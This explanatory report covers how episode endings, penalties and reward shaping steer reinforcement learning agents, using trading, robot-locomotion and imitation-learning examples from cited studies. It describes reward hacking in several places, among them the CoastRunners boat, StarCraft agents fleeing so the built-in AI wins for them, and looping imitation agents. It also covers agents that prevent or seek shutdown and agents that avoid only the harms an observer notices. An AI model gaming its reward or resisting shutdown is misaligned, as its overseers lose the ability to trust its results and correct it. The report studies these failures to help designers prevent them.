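# Constraining reinforcement learning agents with episode endings, penalties and reward shaping

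## What can a designer change to steer a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened but doesn't give the correct answer. Over many attempts, it shifts towards whatever behaviour has brought in the most reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and Atari games, control robots, trade securities and, more recently, bring language models closer to what their users prefer. Engineers write the environment and the reward, and a learning algorithm produces the behaviour from those. An engineer who dislikes the behaviour therefore has to change the conditions of training rather than edit the behaviour directly. This report covers three such changes: when an attempt ends, which events reduce the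 agent's reward, and what extra reward it can collect along the way.

### The learning loop

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and the next state, and the cycle repeats until the attempt, called an episode, ends. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), this is harder than learning from labelled examples because the reward may arrive long after the decision that earned it, and because the agent's own actions determine what data it will see next.

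For example, an agent might trade a single stock for 200 steps, one per trading day, starting with 10,000 dollars in cash and a stock price of 100 dollars. The set-up can follow *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026), where the state consists of the cash balance, the stock price, the number of shares the agent owns (its inventory) and indicators computed from past prices, such as moving averages. At each step the agent can sell shares, hold, or buy shares, in this example up to ten at a time. The reward is the change in the account's total value (cash plus shares at the current price) from one step to the next.

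Every trade also has a transaction cost. A common rate is 0.1 per cent of the sum traded, which *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) uses. Suppose the agent buys ten shares at 100 dollars each and the price rises to 102. The purchase and the 1-dollar fee reduce its cash from 10,000 dollars to 8,999. The shares are now worth 1,020, so the account stands at 10,019 and the reward is 19. If the agent then holds while the price falls to 101 and rises to 104, the next two rewards are −10 and 30.

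A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Examples are "buy ten shares when the price is above its 20-day average, otherwise sell ten" and "buy with probability 0.7, hold with probability 0.3". Some randomness is useful during training, because an agent that always takes the same action in a given state never learns what reward the other actions would have earned. In most current systems the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action.

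What the algorithm tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually weighted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the three rewards above give 19 − 9 + 24.3 = 34.3, and with γ = 1 they give 39.

A designer can change how much an agent values later rewards by choosing the discount factor γ. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to finish sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Over the 200 days of the trading example, a factor of 0.99 gives a dollar earned on the last day a weight of less than 14 cents, so it is a poor choice if the designer cares about the closing balance. In another interpretation Murphy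 gives, the agent behaves as though the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

The last basic term is value, the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards. Suppose one step remains, the agent owns ten shares at 100 dollars, and the price will rise by 2 dollars with probability 0.6 or fall by 2 dollars with probability 0.4. Under a policy of holding, the value of this state is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 dollars. Under a policy of selling everything, it is −1 dollar because of the 0.1 per cent fee. If the chance of a rise drops to 0.48, the value of holding falls to −0.8 dollars. That is still better than paying the fee to sell, so the best policy is to hold the shares despite the expected loss.

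### How to tell whether a trading agent is any good

With γ = 1, the rewards in this example add up to the final balance minus the starting balance, because each day's closing value is the next day's opening value and the intermediate values cancel. An agent that climbs steadily from $10,000 to $11,000 therefore earns the same return of 1,000 as one that rises from $10,000 to $12,000, falls to $9,000 and recovers to $11,000. Most investors would not consider them equally good.

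In finance, drawdown and the Sharpe ratio measure the difference. Drawdown is the fall of an account from its highest point so far. The second agent's maximum drawdown was 25 per cent, reached at its low. The Sharpe ratio is the average percentage gain above what a risk-free investment would have paid, divided by the standard deviation of the gains. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8 per cent a year has a ratio of 1 if the standard deviation is 8 per cent, and 0.5 if it is 16 per cent.

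To get such figures before risking money, developers run a backtest. In *AlphaQuanter* (2025), the trained policy trades through a historical period day by day while a simulator tracks cash, shares and fees, and the developers then measure the portfolio's performance. The weakness of this method is that the simulator has to assume what trading costs. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, criticise the common assumption of a flat fee of 10 basis points (0.1 per cent) regardless of order size. In a real market, a big order pushes the price against the buyer. Agents trained without that effect can trade unrealistically often and still look good in a backtest.

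Five algorithms were trained to trade the stocks of the NASDAQ 100 index, once with a flat fee and once with a more realistic cost that grows with the order's share of daily trading volume. One algorithm, run on default settings, turned over 19 per cent of its portfolio per day under the flat fee and 1 per cent under the realistic cost, while its total gain on unseen data fell from 22 to 18 per cent. Another, with tuned settings, gained 34 per cent under the flat fee and 25 per cent under the realistic cost. Its Sharpe ratio barely changed, from 1.06 to 1.03, and its maximum drawdown shrank from 20 to 16 per cent. Some algorithms earned more under the realistic cost. The effect on profit is uncertain because the test covered a single index and a short period, but changing one term in the simulator clearly changed the first algorithm's behaviour.

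### Endings, penalties and extra reward

Write the return out with everything a designer can add to it:

G = Σ γᵗ (rₜ − cₜ + fₜ), summed from t = 0 to T − 1

The task's own reward is r. The designer can change the step T at which the episode ends, and can also subtract a penalty c when something unwanted happens or add a shaping reward f to guide learning.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination happens when the agent reaches a state that closes the episode, such as success or failure, after which no further reward is available. Truncation happens when time runs out on a task that could have continued. The trading episode terminates if the account falls below 8,000 dollars, and it is truncated if it stops on day 200 even though the market opens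 again on day 201. The distinction matters because a learning algorithm should count future reward as zero after a termination but estimate it after a truncation. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

The designer partly decides whether the end on day 200 is part of the task or just a convenient place to stop a training run. It belongs in the task for a fund that must close that day, but not for one that will carry on.

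Penalties are the most familiar of the three tools. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes about the simplest possible case in its currency-trading task. The reward is the position times the price change, minus a constant times the size of any change in position. The constant represents a commission, but a designer could use the same formula without one, just to reduce trading. Abbade and Costa's stock-trading environment also penalizes risk. It subtracts an amount proportional to the square of any increase in drawdown, so the penalty is nine times as large on a day when drawdown deepens by three percentage points as on a day when it deepens by one, and there is no penalty on days of recovery.

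When a reward includes several penalties, the designer has to choose a weight for each, and poorly chosen weights can lead to unwanted behavior. Bista's running example is a group of drones that serve as flying mobile-phone masts. Their reward is a score for good service minus weighted penalties for energy use, collisions and broken rules. If the weight on energy is too high, the drones save their batteries and provide poor service. If the safety weights are too low, the learned policy may break the rules whenever that increases its total reward.

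Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for progress. In the trading example, this could be a small bonus each time the agent closes a position at a profit, so that its first few good trades have some effect on training. Murphy describes shaping as a way to add prior knowledge about which states are good, and warns that it can change which policy is best. Only certain forms are proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

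These tools all work by changing the return, so the agent can still take an unwanted action and get a lower return. A designer can also make an action unavailable. Abbade and Costa's environment does this too, by reducing any order that would exceed a set fraction of a stock's daily trading volume.

### Why not simply reward the aim?

If the designer wants a good trader, why not give the agent a single reward for good trading and leave the rest to the algorithm?

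One reason is that success may be too rare to learn from. Suppose the trading agent received a reward of 1 if it finished day 200 with a gain of 20 per cent and had never suffered a drawdown above 5 per cent, and 0 otherwise. This reward describes what an investor wants fairly well, but an agent that begins by trading at random would hardly ever receive the 1, and until it did, it would have no basis for preferring one policy to another. With only three choices a day there are more than 10⁹⁵ possible sequences of actions, and the reward, when it does come, doesn't show which of the 200 decisions led to it. Murphy calls this the problem of sparse reward, and notes that it arises even when the reward function is entirely correct. Disasters can also be too rare to learn from. An account is seldom wiped out, so a penalty on wipe-outs alone gives the algorithm very little information, whereas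 a penalty on drawdown produces a signal on many ordinary days.

The other reason is that the aim may be too hard to write down. A prudent manager would understand "Take no risk that a prudent manager would refuse", but a simulator can't use that instruction. The reward hypothesis is a well-known conjecture in the field that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Even if it is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and somebody still has to find it.

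So designers make do with a proxy reward, which they program in place of what they want. The change in account value on past prices, for example, is a proxy for something like steady profit in future markets without the risk of ruin.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent the company trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared.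 Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the case as a failure of shaping because the targets, which gave rewards on the way to the finish line, changed the best policy from racing to circling. This seems right, although on OpenAI's account the targets were part of the game's own scoring, which the researchers adopted unchanged. So this failure can occur even if nobody designs a bad bonus, when researchers accept a plausible score without asking what else would earn it.

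The learning algorithm is not at fault either, since it did find a policy with a high score. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a good algorithm may exploit a loophole that a poor one never finds, so a reward that has caused no trouble so far may cause some when a more capable agent is trained on it.

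## What does ending an episode do to the strategy an agent learns?

When an episode terminates, the agent can earn no further reward. Formally, it enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. Termination therefore replaces the agent's expected future return with zero. If that return was positive, ending the episode lowers the agent's total reward, so it learns to avoid doing so. If the return was negative, ending the episode raises the total, so the agent learns to do it early.

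Whether termination works as a punishment depends on the reward the agent would have collected if the episode had continued, which the designer determines by setting the reward for ordinary steps. This is true even when the episode ends in failure, such as when a robot falls over, a vehicle breaks a safety limit or a trading account runs out of money.

### How an agent can learn to seek a fatal hazard

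Suppose a robot has to reach a goal worth 10 points that is 50 steps away. To make it hurry, the designer subtracts 1 point per step. There is also a pit 5 steps away, and falling in destroys the robot and ends the episode. Without discounting, the two returns are:

- goal: 10 − 50 = −40
- pit: −5

The robot's best policy is to walk into the pit. It earns no points for doing so, but it loses fewer points on the way there.

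If the designer adds a penalty D for being destroyed, the pit's return becomes −5 − D, which is worse than −40 only if D is greater than 35. The designer could instead raise the value of the goal above 45 or reduce the points lost per step to less than about 0.22. These thresholds hold only for this layout. If the goal were 100 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 85. Discounting also changes the thresholds because it shrinks later losses the most. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about −33.4 for the goal and −4.9 for the pit, and a penalty of 30 is just enough.

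The designer might try adding 2 points to the reward for every step, so that the robot earns 1 point per step instead of losing 1. Longer episodes gain more from this change. If all episodes had the same length, every policy's return would rise equally and the best policy would stay the same. Without discounting, reaching the goal now returns 60 points and entering the pit only 5, so the robot avoids the pit, but it also has a reason to avoid the goal. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal returns about 46 points, while wandering forever returns 100.

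*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme version of the first case, from a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues. In this model, an optimal agent knows its environment, and its rewards are always negative except in a shutdown state, where the reward is zero. The agent shuts down immediately if it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

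### Bonuses for staying alive

Simulated walking robots show both effects. In the standard tasks, the robot earns reward for moving forward and loses some for effort and for straining its joints. The episode ends if it falls. Many of these tasks also give a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step the robot stays upright.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each. To compare the policies fairly, they left the bonus out of the test scores. The default bonus of 1 did far better than the others. With no bonus, the algorithm had too much difficulty finding a basic gait. Reda and colleagues associate bonuses that are too small with policies that fall forward. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced on the spot and never took a step.

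The size of the bonus may explain this. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in the experiments, a bonus of 5 per step is worth up to 500 points to a figure that stays upright, and a figure that falls loses all of it. Early attempts at walking end in falls, so the learning algorithm got stuck at standing still. Standing still is a local optimum, a policy that small changes only make worse. A figure that walked well would score higher because it would collect both the bonus and the reward for speed. A designer who sees a robot standing still therefore can't conclude that the reward favours standing still overall. The bonus may just have made the first attempts at walking score worse than standing still.

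Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, saw similar stalling in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Trained without discounting or information about the time remaining, it learned to stay actively in place, which at least earned the bonus for being alive.

### When the formula for the reward favours long or short episodes

A designer may create these incentives without writing a survival bonus or a step cost. This happens in imitation learning, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a programmed reward. In one common method, a neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output D is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's.

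Two common formulas turn the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so each step the agent stays in the episode adds to its total reward, while log D is never positive, so each step subtracts from it. Choosing between them therefore favors either long or short episodes before the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through a small example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Under the positive formula, the first move earns a reward of about 0.3 and the second 0.477. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. If the agent instead goes from state 1 to state 2, steps back to state 1, and then repeats the expert's two moves, its return is about 1.06. The step back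 earns roughly nothing, because the expert never made it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. The detour would have a lower return than the expert's route only if the first move's reward were less than about 2 per cent of the second's. So a reward meant to produce imitation favours looping, even though the discriminator has correctly identified the one move the expert didn't make.

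They also tested how much an agent could learn from the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so it carried no information about the expert, and trained an agent on Hopper with the resulting constant positive reward. The agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's episode ends when it falls, so an agent can learn a good deal about not falling from a constant reward for staying in the episode. A respectable score in such a task therefore doesn't prove that an imitation method has learned anything from the demonstrations.

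Agents can learn to end episodes early on purpose when rewards are negative. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training the agent imitates the expert poorly, so the discriminator easily tells them apart and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly end the episode to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert. Later rewards might well have been positive, but an agent that exits early doesn't discover them.

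Their remedy is to have the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state, as it does for any other state, instead of assuming that the absorbing state is worth zero. To do this, they add a marker to the state that shows whether the episode has ended. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the discriminator learns to associate the absorbing state with expert behavior. A learned reward of 0.5 in that state would add 49.5 to the return at γ = 0.99, which can easily outweigh the gain from looping. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block quickly or push one block next to another. With the always-positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With their full method, it learned quickly.

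Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, trained the discriminator without expert data, which left the agent with a negative reward that did not distinguish good behaviour from bad. In several maze tasks the agent still learned to reach the goal, because doing so ended the episode and stopped the negative reward, and it beat an ordinary imitation method. It failed in a maze with lava, where both the lava and the goal end the episode, so a reward that favours a quick ending gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal. Her results are averages over only three training runs, and she could not reproduce the success of a constant reward in her own tasks. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of maze is what one would expect if the agent was learning from the endings. One remedy she discusses is to run all episodes for a fixed length, so that their duration carries no information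 about success.

### Two ways to treat a time limit

Most training runs also stop episodes at a time limit, often because frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations. Such a truncation differs from a termination in one line of the learning algorithm.

Many algorithms learn the value of a state by comparing their current estimate with a target. After a step that earns reward r and leads to the state s′, there are two possible targets:

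- y = r, if nothing follows
- y = r + γv(s′), if the task goes on

Here v(s′) is the algorithm's estimate of the value of the next state. Using it in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping. Suppose the trading agent from the first section earns 19 dollars on day 200 and the algorithm estimates that the next state is worth another 500. With γ = 0.99, the target is 19 if day 200 counts as a termination and 514 if it counts as a truncation.

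An algorithm that uses the first target at every time limit learns inaccurate values if the agent can't observe how much time is left. Take a robot that earns 1 point per step for staying upright in an episode of 300 steps. The value of standing upright is about 95 at the start and 1 on the last step, again with γ = 0.99. If the state describes only the robot's posture, the algorithm can't distinguish these situations, so it learns an average that is wrong for most of them. The average also depends on the agent's behaviour. As Pardo and colleagues point out, an agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode will estimate that the state ends the episode with probability 1/T, while an agent that always moves away at once will estimate the probability as zero.

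They propose two solutions. If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as part of its state, and the algorithm should use y = r when the episode ends. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should bootstrap at the limit and use y = r only when the environment itself ends the episode.

One of their test problems shows why the agent needs to know the remaining time in the first case. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave state B, and it loses 1 point on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't see the remaining time can't learn this, and the best it can do is never jump.

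In another problem, the agent moves on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, each move costs 1, and the episode stops after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on it:

| What the agent learned from | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| No clock, time limit treated as termination | Heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't arrive in time |
| Clock visible, time limit treated as termination | Heads for the nearer goal if it can arrive in time, otherwise stays put |
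| No clock, bootstrapping at the time limit | Heads for the more rewarding goal, however far away |

The second and third agents each learn a policy that is right for a different task. The first agent's policy suits neither task, because its setup leaves the meaning of the time limit undecided.

Knowing how much time is left can also make an agent take more risks. In one driving problem, a car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and the only reward is for reaching the exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward with probability 0.5, while overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. With plenty of time, the car can wait. With nine steps left, it has to advance on every one, and its chance of doing so is about 0.2 per cent if it always waits and 13 per cent if it always overtakes. An agent given the remaining time learned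 to vary its behaviour with that time and its distance from the exit, while agents without this information learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

Towers and colleagues give a racing example of the same choice. If a race terminates after its last lap, a car can cross the finish line so fast that it would crash just beyond it, because the episode ends before the crash. If the end of the last lap is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which may be a little slower but will be safer.

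Pardo and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulated robots. They used PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to train agents on 19 control tasks with and without the remaining time as an input. Including the remaining time significantly improved performance and stability. The gap was larger without discounting, where agents that lacked this input often became drastically worse during training. In the Hopper task, an agent given the remaining time in 300-step episodes learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is sensible if only the distance covered in those 300 steps matters, but it is a bad habit in a robot that is supposed to keep going.

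For robots meant to keep going past the time limit, bootstrapping at the limit worked much better. Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one trained without it. Pardo and colleagues also found that bad handling of time limits could explain why storing more past experience for reuse had made learning much worse in earlier work. The stored experience reflected how often an earlier version of the agent had run out of time. Once the algorithm bootstrapped at the limit, the amount of stored experience hardly mattered.

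Reda and colleagues confirmed the benefit two years later with another algorithm, TD3. The improvement was largest for a four-legged robot and a running figure called HalfCheetah, which both often reach the limit of 1,000 steps. A robot that nearly always falls before the limit has less to gain.

Common software now incorporates these results. Gymnasium has separate signals for termination and truncation, and Dsouza reproduces code from Stable Baselines 3 that adds the discounted value of the last state whenever an episode times out. But software can't determine whether a deadline is part of the task, and the wrong setting is easy to miss because agents may still perform tolerably well with it. Pardo and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the limit is so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it, because something in the state (such as the distance covered) indicates the time,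 or because heavy discounting masks the problem.

### What a fall rule hides

Episode endings also determine which situations the agent can learn about. In walking tasks, the episode commonly stops and the robot starts again if its torso drops below a certain height, which was 0.7 metres in the Hopper task that Pardo and colleagues used.

In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for ending an episode when a robot falls. It saves computing time that the robot would spend thrashing on the ground, and it makes learning easier. The algorithm judges each action by everything that follows it, so if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then lies on the floor losing points for wasted effort, those losses count against the good steps. Ending the episode at the fall prevents those losses.

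In the collection, Batra and colleagues describe removing the height rule from a humanoid walking task in 2024. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible and classified them by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground nearly all the time. Without the rule, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

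This shows that the simulated body could move forward in a way that the rule had hidden. It doesn't show that an ordinary walking agent would start sliding if someone deleted the rule, because the algorithm was looking for variety as well as speed. Dharna and colleagues mention an older case in which a similar search made a six-legged robot flip upside down and move quickly without using its feet. A designer who trains and tests with the same fall rule learns nothing about what the policy does after a fall. That may be fine in a simulator, but a real robot doesn't return to its starting position when it falls over.

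### Leaving the game while the score keeps counting

An agent can also keep earning reward after it loses control of what happens in an episode. Dharna and colleagues report a case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which each soldier on one side is a separate learning agent. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled that in the first experiments without reward shaping, rewards rose and training seemed to be going as planned. When the team looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent fighter, took over the soldiers, and the agents earned the reward for the battles it won.

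The StarCraft agents had the opposite incentive from the robot in the pit example. The robot lost all later reward, but the agents lost only their later choices, and their later reward was higher without those choices. Running off the edge of the field is much easier to learn than coordinating a team in battle.

The developers changed the logic at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. In principle, ending the episode at the boundary would also have removed the gain, because the agents could not have collected any reward from a later victory. A designer who lets another controller take over therefore has to decide who earns the reward after the handover. The rising reward curve did not reveal the problem, and the team found it only by watching the agents play.

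### When an observer decides to end the episode

So far, the rule for ending an episode has been part of the program, but it can also come from a person. A passenger in a self-driving car may put up with one sharp turn and then take over after the third. The takeover depends on the whole journey, so the last state alone isn't enough to explain it, and the passenger may never give a reason.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, created a model for this called the Termination Markov decision process, or Termination MDP. Each action in each state has a hidden cost to the observer, and the costs add up as the episode goes on. After each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

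ρ(C − b), where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the accumulated cost and b sets how much cost the observer tolerates. With b = 4, the chance of termination at a given step is about 2 per cent when C is 0, 12 per cent when C is 2, and 50 per cent when C is 4. Costs can also be negative, so that good behaviour makes up for earlier mistakes. The agent sees only whether the episode has ended, not the costs.

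That is enough to learn from, because each step without an intervention is also evidence. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Learning is slow when the observer is almost certain to intervene or almost certain not to, because one more bad action then hardly changes the probability of intervention.

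Their practical method has three parts. First, a small group of neural networks learns to predict terminations from recent behaviour, and so estimates the hidden costs. Where the networks disagree, the method uses the lowest estimate, which encourages the agent to try actions whose cost is still uncertain. Second, the agent receives the estimated accumulated cost as part of its state, much as it received the remaining time in the work on time limits. Third, the algorithm weights future reward by the estimated probability that the episode will continue. The weight on the next state's value was either γ or zero in the methods described above, but here it can fall anywhere between them, and it decreases as the observer becomes more likely to end the episode.

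Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method in a driving game on a five-lane road, where the agent earned reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked it when the car picked up coins. In another, five people had marked the points at which they would have stopped a drive because of "continual discomfort", and a model trained on 512 such interruptions played the passenger. The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty whenever the passenger ends the episode. The average rewards over five training runs, not counting penalties, were:

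| Method | Coins | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty on termination | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Learned costs, also subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Learning the costs worked better than using a fixed penalty in both versions, though the advantage was small with the human data. Also subtracting the estimated costs from the reward helped in one version and hurt in the other, and its effect was just as unpredictable in four simple arcade games. With this extra penalty, the score fell from 8.2 to 2.3 in Breakout but rose from 1.4 to 2.4 in Seaquest. Training also took 67 per cent longer than ordinary training. The evidence supports modelling the observer over guessing a single penalty, but it comes from small games, and no live passenger was present during training.

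Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward do not really conflict, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This holds in their model, where every reward lies between 0 and 1. If each step gave a negative reward instead, an agent that had learned what annoys an observer such as a passenger could use that knowledge to end the episode and stop its losses. Even with positive rewards, the agent learns only what makes the observer intervene, so it has no reason to avoid harm that the observer fails to notice.

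### Making an agent neutral about how long it runs

In the driving game, the designer wants the agent to avoid being stopped, but the same incentive is a problem in a system that people may need to switch off. An agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if it expects to gain reward by running longer, and a reason to cause shutdown if it expects to lose reward by running longer.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley derived a similar result in 2024 without assuming that the agent maximises a numerical reward. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, he considers agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. He assumes, among other things, that their preferences are consistent in certain ways, that they plan by reasoning backwards from later choices, and that they care only about what results, not about whether anyone has manipulated the button. Under these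 conditions the agents act on their preferences between the outcomes, so those that think they can do more good while running choose to prevent shutdown, and those that think they would do better switched off choose to cause it. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues proposed a way to train such an agent in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). The agent should have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. If it will run for ten steps, it should do as well as it can in that time, and likewise for twenty, but it should not favour either length.

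In one reward scheme, the agent plays a series of short episodes on a grid, collecting coins, and can choose in each episode whether to delay its shutdown. Its reward depends on the coins it collects as a share of the most it could have collected in an episode of that length, so a longer episode is not worth more just because it contains more coins. The reward shrinks each time the agent chooses a length it has already chosen in the same series.

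Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent always collects every coin and earns 1 per episode, multiplied by 0.9 for each time it has already chosen that episode length. Choosing the long episode ten times earns about 6.5 in total, while choosing each length five times earns about 8.2. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as many coins as possible either way. In the 2024 experiments, simple agents learned to do both.

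This scheme removes the reward for lasting longer, whereas the Termination MDP teaches the agent what will get it stopped. It is less clear whether the resulting agent is indifferent in the sense Thornley needs. The scheme rewards a balanced mixture of lengths, so an agent that cared only about its total reward over the series would make the same random choices in training as one that didn't care how long it ran. The two could behave differently once nobody was counting how often they chose each length.

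## How large must a penalty be to rule out a behaviour?

In the pit example, the robot stayed out of the pit only if the penalty for falling in exceeded 35 points, and that figure rose to 85 when the goal was twice as far away. Most designers can't work out every route in advance like this, so they need a penalty that is large enough wherever the goal and the hazards are. If the agent can avoid disaster with certainty, such a penalty exists and is fairly easy to calculate. Otherwise, under any finite penalty, the agent still weighs the risk of disaster against the reward it could gain by taking that risk.

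### A bound that works for any layout

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a sufficient penalty from the range of the ordinary rewards, the discount factor and the time a disaster takes to arrive. They call an action unsafe if nothing the agent does afterwards can prevent the disaster. For example, a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian has already taken an unsafe action.

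Suppose that every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that disaster follows an unsafe action within H steps. From then on, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses C points per step for ever. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max on each of the H steps before the disaster, which gives a return of

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

At worst, an agent that stays safe earns r_min on every step for ever, a return of r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to win if even this worst case beats the best unsafe case. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

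C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 per step if H = 10 and 1.73 if H = 100. Losing C on every step for ever is equivalent to a one-off penalty of C / (1 − γ), so the corresponding one-off penalties are about 10.6 and 173. For H = 10, the agent can earn at most 9.6 after discounting in the ten steps before the disaster, and a penalty of 10.6 ten steps later cancels this because its discounted value is also 9.6.

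The penalty must be much larger if the agent is short-sighted. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, a one-off penalty must be about 376,000. The agent can gain at most 10 points before the disaster, but when it decides, a point lost 100 steps later counts for less than 0.00003.

The bound can also be higher than necessary. In the pit example, rewards run from −1 to 9 (the last step earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1). The robot falls one step after the fatal move, so H = 1. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a one-off penalty of about 110, but 30 was enough. The formula gives a higher figure because it covers the case where a safe robot never finds the goal and loses a point on every step forever.

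Thomas and colleagues built a learning algorithm around the bound. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to simulate ten steps ahead from situations the agent has already encountered, so the agent can learn about many disasters without causing them. After each episode, it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots, removing the survival bonuses because those already discourage falling. Averaged over five training runs, it matched or beat the returns of several safety methods that had no such model, with a fraction of the violations. The model probably explains part of this improvement, but the penalty mattered too, since a similar model-based algorithm without it had more violations.

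### Why a finite penalty can be enough

A robot that never moves may be perfectly safe, so a designer also wants good performance. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a large enough penalty can deliver both. Under their assumptions, there is a finite threshold p*. If the one-off penalty for failure is above p*, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever that is still possible, and earns as much reward as any policy that does so.

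The proof uses the fact that a policy that never fails incurs no penalty. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the return of unsafe policies but leaves the ranking of the safe ones unchanged. This is why, in theory, a penalty far above the threshold does no harm.

The theorem assumes that rewards have upper and lower limits, that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and that failure follows within some maximum time T once it has become unavoidable. The threshold is then

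p* = (A + B − V) / γᵀ

Here A is an upper limit on the reward the agent can collect between the point of no return and the failure. B is the largest immediate reward for an unsafe action minus the smallest for a safe one, all divided by γ. V is the lowest value, under the best safe policy, of any state from which the agent can still avoid failure. Designers seldom know all these quantities, so the formula is more useful for predicting what will raise the threshold than for calculating it.

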